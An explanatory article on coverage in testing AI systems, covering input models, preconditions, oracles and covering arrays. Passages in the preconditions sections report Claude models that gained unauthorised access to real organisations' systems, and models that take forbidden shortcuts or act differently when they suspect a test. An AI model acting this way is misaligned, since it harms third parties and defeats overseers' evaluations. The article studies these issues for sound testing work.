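# Testing AI systems by sampling combinations of inputs and preconditions: what coverage claims can support

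## Why every combination of inputs and preconditions cannot be tested

Software testing means running a program under chosen conditions and checking what it does. Nearly every program can meet more situations than anyone could run, so a test suite (a set of test cases) is a sample, and a passing result describes only that sample. Engineers developed much of the theory for programs that followed written rules, and now apply it to image classifiers, chatbots and agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps). "Coverage" usually means how much of what could be tested a sample includes. People use the word for several different measurements, so the conclusions a high figure can support depend on what the tester counted.

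### The parts of a test

An online shop might use a language model as a customer-service assistant that reads messages, looks up orders and can issue refunds. A tester sets up an account with one delivered order, types "My parcel never came, I want my money back", and checks whether the assistant investigates before it issues a refund. The message is the input. The account, the order and the assistant's authority to issue refunds are preconditions, meaning the state of the system and its surroundings before the input arrives. The international standard for testing concepts, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), defines a test case as a set of preconditions, inputs and expected results. Its preconditions include the state of the test environment, any databases and the tested item. The output is whatever the system then does. Under the standard, this includes changes to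 data and messages sent, so a refund and an apology are both outputs.

Testers need a way to determine whether an output is right, which they call an oracle. The *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3*, published by ASTQB, the American board that certifies testers, lists an existing system, other software, a user manual and a person's specialist knowledge as examples. It excludes the program's own code.

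A failure is an output that departs from the expected result, and a fault is the flaw behind it. Cerquozzi, Decoutere and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus*, describe the usual chain: a person makes an error, the error leaves a fault (also called a defect or bug) in the product, and running the faulty part may cause a failure. Testing can miss faults because, while some cause a failure every time the program reaches them, others do so only in particular circumstances or never. If a fault in the assistant causes a failure only when the order database is slow, no number of tests with a fast database will reveal it.

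The standard defines exhaustive testing as an approach that tests "all combinations of input values and preconditions", and a note adds that the number of possible tests makes this impossible in nearly all non-trivial situations. Cerquozzi and colleagues list the same point among their seven principles of testing, after the principle that tests can show the presence of faults but cannot prove their absence. The two principles are connected, because a tester who had run every combination, with a faultless oracle and a system that always behaved the same way, would have proved the absence of faults. The definition also applies to AI, since ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) applies the same series of standards to AI systems.

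### How fast the number grows

To count combinations, a tester first has to cut the situation into pieces. A factor is one thing the tester varies, and its values are the settings it can take. For the shop's assistant a modest plan might look like this:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the message | English, Spanish, Polish, Arabic | 4 |
| Request | refund, late parcel, new address, cancellation, complaint | 5 |
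| Tone | polite, curt, angry | 3 |
| State of the order | unpaid, in transit, delivered, returned | 4 |
| Refund authority | none, up to a limit, unlimited | 3 |
| Order database | working, slow, down | 3 |
| Conversation so far | none, short, long | 3 |

Language, request and tone describe the input, and the other four factors are preconditions. The joint space is the set of all combinations that the plan allows, which here number 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6,480. At five seconds per test, running them all takes nine hours.

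Adding the customer's device, the payment method, the age of the account and the version of the returns policy, with three values each, multiplies the number of combinations by 81, to 524,880. A test run that took a night would then take a month. In general, *n* factors with *v* values each give *v*ⁿ combinations.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a paper on searching for failures in language-model applications, describes a hypothetical test of a model against malicious prompts. The prompts vary in eight features (the paper's word for factors), such as content, style of persuasion and share of misspelled words. With five values per feature, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At five seconds per test, running them all would take more than 20 days without a break. The total depends heavily on how finely the tester divides each feature into values. The eight features in the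 paper's actual safety tests give only 5,600 combinations.

The study's in-car navigation assistant has 13 features, including venue type, cuisine, price, rating, parking, politeness and slang, which yield 11,664,000 combinations. Testing them all would take 675 days at five seconds per test. It would probably take longer, because the study's roughly 234,000 tests took more than 24 days, or about nine seconds each. At that rate, testing every combination would take over three years.

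Adding computers divides the testing time by a fixed number, but every new factor multiplies it again. A thousand copies running at once would cut 675 days to about 16 hours. Five more features with five values each would then raise the time to nearly six years.

The count also covers descriptions of requests, each of which can be worded in many ways. In the navigation study, a second language model turns each description into a sentence. A polite search for an Italian bar with a rating of 4, for example, becomes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4", though many other sentences would fit. The study limited requests to twelve words, but a vocabulary of just 1,000 words already allows 10³⁶ strings of that length. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to run. A tester who ran all 11,664,000 combinations would therefore leave almost every possible request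 untried.

### What AI systems add

Ordinary software also has too many combinations to test, so testers have long grouped inputs that the program should treat alike and tried one or two from each group. If a checkout gives free delivery above $50, orders of $60 and $70 belong in the same group, and a programmer can confirm this by reading the code. Such grouping is much riskier with language models. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes their behaviour as extraordinarily sensitive to phrasing, with failures that can be sparse and subtle, so that real confidence often requires millions of inputs. A model may treat two refund requests differently even though they mean the same thing. Systems that take images also have too many possible inputs to test. The number of possible grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 24,000 digits.

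The customer's message is also only part of what the model receives. Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, describe an "input explosion problem". The operator's standing instructions, the user's prompt, settings such as temperature (roughly, how random the choice of words is) and the retained conversation all affect the output. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) adds system state and external knowledge to this list. Retained conversation blurs the distinction between input and precondition, since yesterday's message was an input when it arrived and is a precondition today.

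Even if the tester holds all of that constant, the same test may pass one day and fail the next. ISO/IEC/IEEE calls a system non-deterministic if it does not always produce the same outputs and final state from the same inputs and starting state. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Turning this randomness off does not fully solve the problem because, as Dussa-Zieger and colleagues note, rounding and parallel hardware can also make the outputs of large networks vary. A combination that fails one time in twenty has about a 60 per cent chance of passing ten runs in a row. Each combination in the joint space therefore needs repeated runs, which multiplies the 675 days by the number of runs.

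AI systems are also less completely specified than conventional software. In a conventional shop system, the refund rule is written in a requirements document and in the code. The assistant has written instructions too, but much of how it responds to an angry message in Polish comes from its training data. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues observe that AI development is often exploratory, with requirements that change, stay incomplete or do not exist. Terragni adds that a failing test in classical software points to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a model's failure may lie in billions of parameters trained on data that the tester never saw. A tester who can read the code may see that tone never enters the refund calculation and drop that factor from the plan, but nobody can yet reliably rule out a factor by inspecting the parameters of a large model.

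Testers must also judge each result. In a technical report on testing AI, ISO/IEC (2020) calls the oracle problem, the difficulty of determining the expected result, the main challenge. An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, and people disagree about them. Sorokin and colleagues had ten BMW participants rate 30 exchanges of the kind their navigation assistant handles. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity, agreement was 0.62 on whether the answer addressed the request and 0.43 on how direct it was.

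Human raters are too expensive for thousands of tests, so the oracle that judges the outputs is often another model. Sorokin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Against reference labels, it had an F1 score of 0.79 on safety and 0.71 on navigation. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and a perfect judge scores 1. The newer GPT-5-Chat did no better, at 0.77 and 0.70, which suggests that the limit comes partly from the task rather than the judge. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues also warn that a second AI system may reproduce the biases or errors of the first, which these scores do not measure directly.

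Terragni favours metamorphic testing, an oracle that needs no labelled answers. It compares the outputs for two versions of a question, and if a paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged but the answer changes, the test reports a failure. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on three older models, and on average 18 per cent failed. The group checked 937 of the reported failures by hand and found that about 62 per cent were real. This check could not measure how many failures the tests had missed. An AI system can therefore pass a test because the oracle wrongly accepted its output.

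An agent changes the database and the permissions as it works, whereas a simple chatbot leaves them as the tester set them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, acts on it and then observes the result, sometimes for hundreds of steps; resolving a reported issue in a software project often takes more than 40. If the shop's assistant cancels an order at its second step, its third step starts without that order, a precondition that the assistant created and the tester may never have planned for. Conventional programs change state as well, but their designers can often draw the states on a diagram. If each of 40 steps could return one of three results, there would be about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ paths. Many of these could never happen, but nobody has a list of which ones. The paper also points out that a misunderstanding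 at the first step can go unnoticed until the end of the run, which makes it hard to tell which step caused the failure.

Test results also go out of date. According to Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, an updated model is typically a new system that needs to be tested again. A system that keeps learning after release is even harder to test, since it may change during the tests or because of them.

### What a suite might be asked to show

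The joint space lists each of the assistant's 6,480 combinations once, but some occur far more often than others in real use. Polite English questions about late parcels, with the database working, might make up a tenth of all traffic, while an angry refund request in Arabic for a returned order during an outage might occur once a year. The operational distribution is how often each combination of inputs and preconditions occurs in real use. A tester cannot get it by multiplying the frequencies of single values, because the values are not independent. Late parcels make customers angry, for example, and outages make conversations longer. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues call for a statistically significant sample from operational data, because a model's training data never quite match the conditions of its use. A test suite that samples combinations in proportion to traffic can miss failures that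 a suite spread evenly over the joint space finds, and vice versa.

Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for which kind of sample is good enough to test agents, and practitioners rely on judgements specific to each project. Part of the difficulty is that people use a test suite to answer different questions. The shop's manager, looking at a row of passed tests, may want to know which combinations the tester ran, how often the assistant will fail with real customers, or whether any failure of a given kind remains, such as a refund paid to the wrong person.

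## Choosing the factors and values that stand for the real space

A coverage figure is the number of combinations tested divided by the number allowed by the input model, which is the tester's list of factors, values and forbidden combinations. The figure does not measure coverage of the real space of situations, so what the shop's manager can learn from the passed tests depends on how well the list represents that space. A tester can raise the figure by running more tests or by writing a shorter list, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which happened.

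### Building an input model

Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its mailbox and bank account. The agent reads messages from suppliers, and the owner can let it pay bills of up to $1,000 on its own.

The tester starts by choosing factors, the things that could change the agent's behaviour or change which behaviour is right. Matthias Grochtmann and Klaus Grimm gave this work a standard form in 1993 with the classification tree method. The tester draws each relevant aspect as a branch, divides it into classes that do not overlap, and makes a test by picking one class from every branch. The method organises the choices, but testers still have to make them without an algorithm, using the specification, past incidents and their own sense of what might go wrong. The count of combinations therefore omits any factor that nobody thinks of.

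Next the tester divides each factor into values. For sums of money, these come from groups that the system should treat alike, which testers call equivalence classes: bills of $200 and $300 both fall under the limit, so one of them will do. Errors tend to gather at the edges of a class, because a programmer can easily write "less than" where "at most" was meant. The tester therefore adds $1,000.00, the largest sum the agent may pay alone, and $1,000.01, the smallest it may not. A first model might look like this:

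| Factor | Part of the test | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | input | new bill, reminder, change of bank details | 3 |
| Amount | input | none, $200, $1,000.00, $1,000.01 | 4 |
| Sender | input | supplier's usual address, supplier's name at a new address, colleague forwarding the message | 3 |
| Permission | precondition | read only, prepare payments, pay up to $1,000 | 3 |
| Payment tool | precondition | working, timing out, confirming orders it never recorded | 3 |
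| Supplier record | precondition | current, out of date, two firms with the same name | 3 |
| Memory | precondition | empty, a note that the owner dislikes questions about small bills | 2 |
| Earlier messages | precondition | none, the owner's order to clear every bill today | 2 |
| Network access | precondition | mail and bank only, open internet | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 7,776 combinations. The tester excludes those that cannot occur. An agent with read-only permission cannot place orders, so the tool cannot falsely confirm one. The tester also decides that a change of bank details never includes an amount, while bills and reminders always do. These two rules leave 4,032 combinations.

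The rule about amounts is a mistake. A message can announce new bank details and ask for $200 in the same paragraph, and this is a familiar form of invoice fraud. The tester ruled the combination out as impossible because no example came to mind, and so removed some of the most dangerous cases from the model. Restoring them adds 1,728 combinations to the original 4,032, for a total of 5,760. The coverage of a suite that ran all the original combinations drops from 100 per cent to 70 per cent, although no test has changed.

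What the tester counts matters as much as the list of factors and values. Four well-chosen tests can include every value in the table at least once, so the tester can report that the suite covers all values, even though it runs only about 0.1% of the 4,032 combinations. Covering arrays are lists of tests that include every pair or triple of values, which is a middle ground between covering every value and covering every combination.

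Finally, the tester has to turn each combination into something that can run. For example, to run "a reminder for $1,000.01 from the usual address, with an out-of-date supplier record", the tester writes an email, invents a supplier, funds a mock bank account and sets up a database with last year's account number in it. This concrete version is called a realization of the combination. It also has many properties that the model leaves out, such as the subject line, the invoice format, the time of day and the other forty messages in the mailbox, and each of these takes some value in the test whether or not the tester chose it.

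### Preconditions as factors

Six of the nine factors in the table are preconditions, and a test suite that varied only the emails would hold all six fixed. Varying permission matters because it changes the right answer. When an ordinary $200 bill arrives, the agent should pay it, prepare the payment for the owner or only report it, depending on what the owner has allowed. The user's role can also change the right answer. Huo and colleagues point out that an answer acceptable to a technical lead may not suit a product manager.

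The other preconditions mostly affect what the agent knows. If the supplier record is out of date, an agent that reads the email perfectly still sends money to a closed account. If two firms share a name, the agent should ask the owner, but the note in its memory discourages this. Open internet access lets the agent look up a supplier's new bank details on a page that anyone could have written. A payment tool that times out may do no harm by itself, because a cautious agent checks whether the payment went through. But if the agent has also been ordered to clear every bill today, it may pay twice.

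Testers seldom vary such conditions. Huo and colleagues cite evidence from open-source agent projects that only 7 to 8 per cent of tests concern matters such as security, performance and resilience, and most of those deal with security. To test resilience, testers must deliberately make a tool time out or return data in an unexpected format, and agent frameworks rarely provide a way to do this.

Even a tester who deliberately plants a false fact may not control the condition under test. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted false facts for agents working in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. Some runs changed the payment category in a record the agent read. Others blocked a change to a flight reservation while the tool still returned "success", much like the payment tool in the table that confirms orders it never recorded. In every case the agent could have discovered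 the truth with its ordinary tools before relying on the falsehood, for example by reading the reservation again.

The tester sets the planted error, but the agent's own actions determine whether it sees the contrary evidence. Across 1,191 runs with planted errors, there were 44 in which the agent relied on the false fact and also saw the contrary evidence at some point. In 17 of these, it saw the evidence before first using the fact, and in the other 27 it saw the evidence only afterwards. A tester measuring how often agents ignore contrary evidence could count only the 17. Nobody can promise coverage of this factor in advance, because its value is known only from the record of the run.

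### A precondition that was false

A tester can also be wrong about a precondition that seemed fixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

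An input model for those exercises would probably have listed network access with a single value, "none". A coverage count based on it would have included combinations that never ran and omitted those that did. Treating the network access stated in the prompt and the access actually available as separate factors fixes this. With two values each, they give four combinations, two of which contain a false statement. Someone also has to check the real setting during the run, since a plan records only what the tester intended. Checking afterwards is laborious. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, missed a set in which models also had access, and later widened the search to about 481 million.

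Correcting the network setting would still have left a gap in the input model. Anthropic reports that it had never tested an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was simulated or real and had no intended solution within its scope. Either condition alone might have looked harmless in a test plan. Anthropic has since added such a case and rerun parts of the incidents with edited evidence, which amounts to varying one factor while holding the rest fixed. Claude Mythos 5 barely changed its actions when the signs that the setting was real became clearer, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognised its target as a real company, and it attacked much less often once the testers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The factor that mattered for one model was therefore of limited use for predicting the other's behaviour,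 and an input model that worked for an earlier system may omit factors that matter for its successor.

### Being a test as a hidden factor

Every test shares a precondition that real use lacks, namely that the system is being tested. In an input model, this is a factor with only one value, so it adds no combinations, and a suite can reach 100 per cent coverage without varying it. This is harmless with a conventional program, such as one that calculates refunds, because its output doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. It becomes a problem if a system can recognise a test and act differently in one.

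Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on the institute's examinations of models before release. In one of these, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The 96 per cent figure comes from one test of a pre-release version, and a model that considers whether it is being evaluated may still act exactly as it would have otherwise.

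Whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is harder to measure. Anthropic reviewed transcripts from its own audits using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. cheema objects that these figures don't show the direction or size of the change. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or take more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

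Two experiments turned a model's suspicion that it is being tested into a factor by writing it into the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick study that its author calls tentative, gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when a line added to the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent.

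In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, an OpenAI study, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that merely telling an agent about the evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. These results may conflict less with peralice's than they seem to, because peralice's extra line also hints at what the benchmark measures. Differences between the models could equally explain the discrepancy.

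Hsu and Arnesen also compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, where an agent in the middle of a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often misidentified what a test was for. So a tester cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

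For the email agent, the tester could add a factor for what the prompt discloses about testing, with values such as "nothing", "this is a test" and "this is a test of payment safety". Varying this factor would measure how sensitive the agent is to being told about the test. The factor would still lack a value for a situation that the agent takes for real, because a prompt that does not mention a test can still look like one. Comparisons with real use, like Hsu and Arnesen's, come closer to supplying that value, but they depend on finding real decisions that resemble the tested ones.

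### One combination, many realizations

A tester marks a combination as covered after running one realization of it. Coverage figures therefore rest on the assumption that a combination's realizations either all pass or all fail.

In conventional software, a programmer can often confirm this from the code, as with the checkout's free-delivery rule. The email agent's payment tool may contain a similar rule, but a language model decides whether to call the tool, and every word of the email affects its calculation. The class "$1,000.01" includes emails that give the amount in figures, in words, or in the European format "1.000,01", which a model might read as one dollar. The table also has no row for an email containing two $600 bills, where it is unclear whether the limit applies to each bill or to the total.

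Metamorphic tests by Terragni's group showed that two versions of one question can get conflicting answers. The difference was starker in peralice's experiment, where Fable 5.2 behaved very differently on prompts with and without the extra line. In an input model with no factor for disclosure, those prompts represent the same combination.

The assumption is that *p*, the share of a combination's realizations that fail, is always 0 or 1. If *p* is 0.05, a single realization picked at random passes 95 times in 100, and the tester then records a faulty combination as passing. The chance that *k* realizations, picked independently, expose at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At *p* = 0.05, raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 59 realizations per combination, or 237,888 tests for the 4,032 combinations. Running the same email 59 times is not a substitute, because it measures the randomness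 of the model's output and leaves the other wordings untested.

Testers often generate realizations with a second language model, as Sorokin and colleagues did for their navigation requests. This makes large numbers practical, but the emails it produces may all be fluent, complete and similar, while real suppliers send photographs of invoices, forward long threads and forget to mention the amount. If so, fifty-nine generated emails are weaker evidence than the formula implies, because they represent only a small part of the emails that fit the combination.

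A tester can respond by making the troublesome detail a factor. For example, the way the amount is written in the email could become a tenth row in the table. With three values, it would nearly triple the number of combinations. But the new, smaller classes rest on the same assumption, and further splitting can't remove it as long as a class contains more than one possible email. A simpler precaution is for the tester to report how many realizations of each combination they ran and how they chose them.

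### Outputs as factors

The tester can instead classify what the system does. For the email agent, one factor could be the money that moved (none, the right amount, the wrong amount), another the recipient, and a third whether the agent's report to the owner was true. The tester would then look for situations that produce each combination, such as a payment to the wrong firm that the agent reports as correct. Many different emails could produce the same combination, and the tester does not have to guess which features of an email matter.

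Rihani (2026) formalizes this idea in *Reverse N-Wise Output-Oriented Testing for AI/ML and Quantum Computing Systems*. The tester divides each of *q* output dimensions into classes. A combination of classes is feasible if at least one input produces it. An output covering array of strength *s* is a table with one column per dimension. For any *s* columns, every feasible combination of their classes appears in at least one row. When *s* = 2, for example, the table includes every feasible pair of classes from different dimensions.

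Each row is only a target, and the tester still has to find an input that hits it. For a target row *w*\*, Rihani searches for the input *x* that minimises

L(*x*; *w*\*) = Σⱼ δ(πⱼ(fⱼ(*x*)), *w*ⱼ\*) + λR(*x*).

fⱼ(*x*) is the system's output in dimension *j*, πⱼ assigns that output to a class, and δ is 0 if the class matches the target and 1 if it does not. The sum counts the dimensions that do not yet match the target. R(*x*) keeps the search among feasible inputs, and λ sets its weight. One version of the search starts with 200 candidate inputs, keeps the best ones, varies them and repeats. It uses only the system's outputs, so it works on a model whose parameters the tester cannot see.

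Rihani tried the method on a classifier that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The output had five dimensions: the prediction, its confidence, its calibration (whether the confidence was too low, about right or too high), whether the result favoured one sex, and whether it favoured one age group. The prediction had two classes and the others three each, giving 162 combinations. Rihani then planted eight faults in the system and compared several ways of choosing tests, including an input-based suite that covered every pair of values of six input features, and property-based tests, which check one stated property at a time.

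| Way of choosing tests | Tests | Output pairs covered | Planted faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-based | 25 | 62.3% | 3 of 8 |
| Random | 25 | 58.1% | 2 of 8 |
| Metamorphic | 50 | 68.9% | 3 of 8 |
| Property-based | 50 | 71.4% | 4 of 8 |
| Random | 189 | 89.2% | 6 of 8 |
| Output-based | 189 | 96.8% | 8 of 8 |

The output-based suite found eight faults and the input-based suite found three, but the output-based suite had more than seven times as many tests. Random testing found six faults instead of two with the same increase in tests. At equal size, the output-based suite found two more faults than random testing, and the input-based suite found one more. These margins are small, and they come from eight faults and a single data set.

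Even the comparison at 189 tests matches the two methods only on the number of final tests. According to Rihani, the search takes 100 to 200 model calls per target, so 189 targets take between 18,900 and 37,800 calls, while the random suite needed 189. If a person has to judge every result, counting final tests is reasonable, since judging takes the most effort. If the judging is automatic, a fair comparison needs a random suite of at least 18,900 tests, which Rihani did not run.

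The planted faults were errors of calibration, unfairness by sex or age, and mistakes near the decision threshold. These also suited the method, because its output dimensions describe most of them directly. The covering array saved no effort here, because 189 tests are more than the 162 possible output combinations. The results also call for caution because they list 322 output pairs per test for the output-based suite, although the five dimensions have only 78 pairs in total.

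Output coverage also has a less certain denominator than input coverage. The tester can count the combinations in an input model before running any tests, but which output combinations are feasible depends on the system's behaviour, which the tests are meant to discover. If the search never finds an email that makes the agent pay the wrong company and report success, such an email may not exist, or the search may have been too weak to find it. The firm's owner also would not want full coverage of that table, because it would mean the agent had produced every failure listed there.

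## Covering arrays: testing every pair or triple of values

The email agent's corrected input model allows 5,760 combinations. Thirty tests would leave nearly all of them untried, but could still cover every pair of values from any two factors, such as each level of permission with each state of the payment tool, or each kind of sender with each state of the supplier record. A list of tests that does this is called a covering array. Testers like this method because most failures in the ordinary software that researchers have studied depended on only a few factors at once.

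### A covering array of five tests

The notation CA(*N*; *t*, *k*, *v*) stands for a covering array of *N* tests on *k* factors with *v* values each. For any *t* of the factors, each of the *v*ᵗ combinations of their values appears in at least one test. The array's strength is *t*, so strength 2 covers every pair of values and strength 3 covers every triple.

Here is a complete array of strength 2 for four of the email agent's preconditions, cut down to two values each:

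| Test | Permission | Payment tool | Memory | Earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay up to $1,000 | timing out | note against questions | order to clear every bill |
| 2 | pay up to $1,000 | working | empty | none |
| 3 | prepare payments | timing out | empty | none |
| 4 | prepare payments | working | note against questions | none |
| 5 | prepare payments | working | empty | order to clear every bill |

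Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. In the permission and payment tool columns, for example, test 1 has "pay" with "timing out", test 2 has "pay" with "working", test 3 has "prepare" with "timing out", and tests 4 and 5 both have "prepare" with "working". There are six ways to choose two columns, which makes 24 pairs of values, and the five tests cover them all. Testing every combination would take 16 tests. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, five is the smallest possible number for this case.

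Suppose the agent pays a bill twice whenever the tool times out and the owner has ordered it to clear every bill. Test 1 triggers this failure without the tester having to guess that these two factors matter. But no test combines authority to pay, a tool that times out and an empty memory, so the tests would miss a failure that needs all three. The five tests cover only 20 of the 32 possible triples.

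The word "whenever" also matters, because one email per row is not enough if the pair makes the agent fail on only 5 per cent of the emails that fit. Using 59 emails per row, as in the earlier calculation, turns five tests into 295. The array guarantees that the tester tries every pair, but a language model may still pass the tests that contain a faulty pair.

### How many tests ten factors need

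A fuller model of the agent might have ten factors with four values each, which gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. There are 45 ways to choose two factors and 16 pairs of values for each choice, for a total of 720 pairs. There are 120 ways to choose three factors and 64 triples of values for each choice, for a total of 7,680 triples.

The number of tests in a covering array, *N*, must be at least *v*ᵗ, because any *t* factors have *v*ᵗ combinations of values and each test covers exactly one of them. This model therefore needs at least 16 tests to cover every pair of values and at least 64 to cover every triple.

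Before looking for a clever suite, it helps to know how well a careless one does. If the tester picks every value at random, with equal chances, a given pair turns up in a given test with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or *v*⁻ᵗ in general. All *N* tests miss it with probability (1 − *v*⁻ᵗ)ᴺ. The average share of combinations that *N* random tests cover is therefore

1 − (1 − *v*⁻ᵗ)ᴺ.

With thirty tests, this covers 1 − (15/16)³⁰ ≈ 86 per cent of the pairs, 1 − (63/64)³⁰ ≈ 38 per cent of the triples and 0.003 per cent of the joint space. All three percentages describe the same suite, so "86 per cent coverage" means little unless the tester specifies that it refers to pairs.

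Thirty random tests still miss about 104 of the 720 pairs. A designed suite can cover all the pairs with 24 tests and all the triples with 112, according to *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010). That paper could prove only that the pairs need at least 19 tests. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Östergård and Stevens, 2019) later showed that seven four-valued factors need 21 tests, so ten need at least 21.

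That result also raises the minimum for triples. The tests in which the first factor has its first value must together contain every pair of values of the other nine factors, which takes at least 21 tests. The same is true for each of the first factor's other three values, so covering every triple takes at least 4 × 21 = 84 tests.

| | Number to cover | Average share covered by 30 random tests | Tests known to be necessary | Tests known to be enough |
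|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 720 | 86% | 21 | 24 |
| Triples | 7,680 | 38% | 84 | 112 |
| Full combinations | 1,048,576 | 0.003% | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Random testing covers most pairs in a few tests and then slows down, because each new test mostly repeats pairs from earlier ones. A 95 per cent chance of covering every pair requires 149 random tests, about six times as many as the designed suite uses. The designed suite has a much smaller advantage on triples. Each test contains 120 triples, so its 24 tests can cover at most 2,880, or 37.5 per cent of all triples, which is about the same as thirty random tests.

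### Why more factors add so few tests

The minimum of *v*ᵗ tests does not depend on *k*, the number of factors. In practice, the number of tests needed rises only slightly with *k*, because each test covers more pairs as factors are added. A test on ten factors covers 45 pairs, whereas a test on 100 covers 4,950.

The formula for random tests shows how slowly the length grows. On average, *N* random tests miss 720 × (15/16)ᴺ pairs, which falls just below one at *N* = 102. At least one suite of that length must therefore miss none, so a covering array with 102 tests exists. This upper limit is loose, since 24 tests are enough. With 100 factors instead of 10, there are 110 times as many pairs, but each extra test still removes an average of one sixteenth of those left, so the limit rises only to 175. With 1,000 factors, it is 247. The limit grows logarithmically, adding about 72 tests each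 time the number of factors is multiplied by ten. Over the same range, the number of possible combinations of all factors grows from about a million to a number with 603 digits.

Mathematicians know the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of values among *k* two-valued factors. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the smallest *N* for which *k* is no larger than the number of ways to choose ⌈*N*/2⌉ things from *N* − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Five tests can cover all pairs for up to four factors, six for up to ten, and fourteen for up to 1,716.

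Adding factors requires almost no extra tests, but each increase in the strength *t* requires many more. For the ten-factor model, the suites that Colbourn and colleagues list grow from 24 tests for pairs to 112 for triples, 508 for combinations of four values, 2,044 for five and 11,197 for six. Dividing a factor into more values also adds many tests.

### Building an array one factor at a time

Finding the shortest array is usually too hard, so most tools produce a reasonably short one instead. NIST offers a library of arrays that it generated with IPOG-F, a version of a greedy method called IPOG. The method starts with every combination of values for the first *t* factors, then adds the remaining factors one at a time. For each new factor, it first extends the existing tests, giving each one the value that covers the most new combinations, and then adds tests for any combinations still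 missing.

The four two-valued factors from the table show the steps. Write the values as 0 and 1:

1. The first two factors give four tests: 00, 01, 10 and 11.
2. Adding the third factor turns these into 000, 011, 101 and 110. They already cover every pair, so no extra test is necessary.
3. Adding the fourth gives 0000, 0111, 1010 and 1101. Two pairs are missing, because the second and fourth factors always have the same value.
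4. No single test can supply both missing pairs, so the method adds two, for a total of six.

The best possible array has five tests. The greedy method misses it because it never revises the first three columns, which looked perfect when it added them. Slower searches can eliminate some of the extra tests. One such search, simulated annealing, makes random changes to a whole array and gradually becomes less likely to accept changes that make it worse. Colbourn and colleagues used it to find a 24-test array that covers every pair of values for up to twelve factors with four values each.

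Extra tests often have positions that can take any value without affecting coverage. In step 4, for instance, each new test needs specific values only for the second and fourth factors. A tester can fill the free positions with combinations that are common in real use, or with triples that the rest of the suite lacks.

Testers used to look up the sizes of the shortest known arrays in Charles Colbourn's online tables, which stopped in 2025. The tables did not include the arrays, so *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) documents many of the constructions for them.

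### Forbidden combinations and unequal numbers of values

Real input models have constraints that forbid some combinations, such as the email agent's read-only permission with a false confirmation. A covering array for such a model must contain every *allowed* combination of *t* values, and no test may include a forbidden one.

The tester can't just delete the tests that break a rule. In the ten-factor model, a test with one forbidden pair may be the only one that contains some of its other 44 pairs. Forbidding a pair can also make the shortest suite longer. Suppose there are three factors with two values each: permission (read only or pay), tool (working or falsely confirming) and memory (empty or with a note). Without constraints, four tests cover every pair. If read-only permission can't be combined with a falsely confirming tool, the read-only agent must be tested with each kind of memory,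 both times with a working tool. The falsely confirming tool must also be tested with each kind of memory, both times with an agent that can pay. None of these four tests combines an agent that can pay with a working tool, so the tester needs a fifth.

Rules can also combine to forbid a pair of values that no single rule forbids. If paying requires the payment tool, and the tool requires network access, then paying without network access is impossible, and a generator that doesn't account for this will try to generate a test that cannot exist. Serra and colleagues point out that finding the shortest pairwise suite for two-valued factors is easy when every pair is allowed but becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden. No known method always solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

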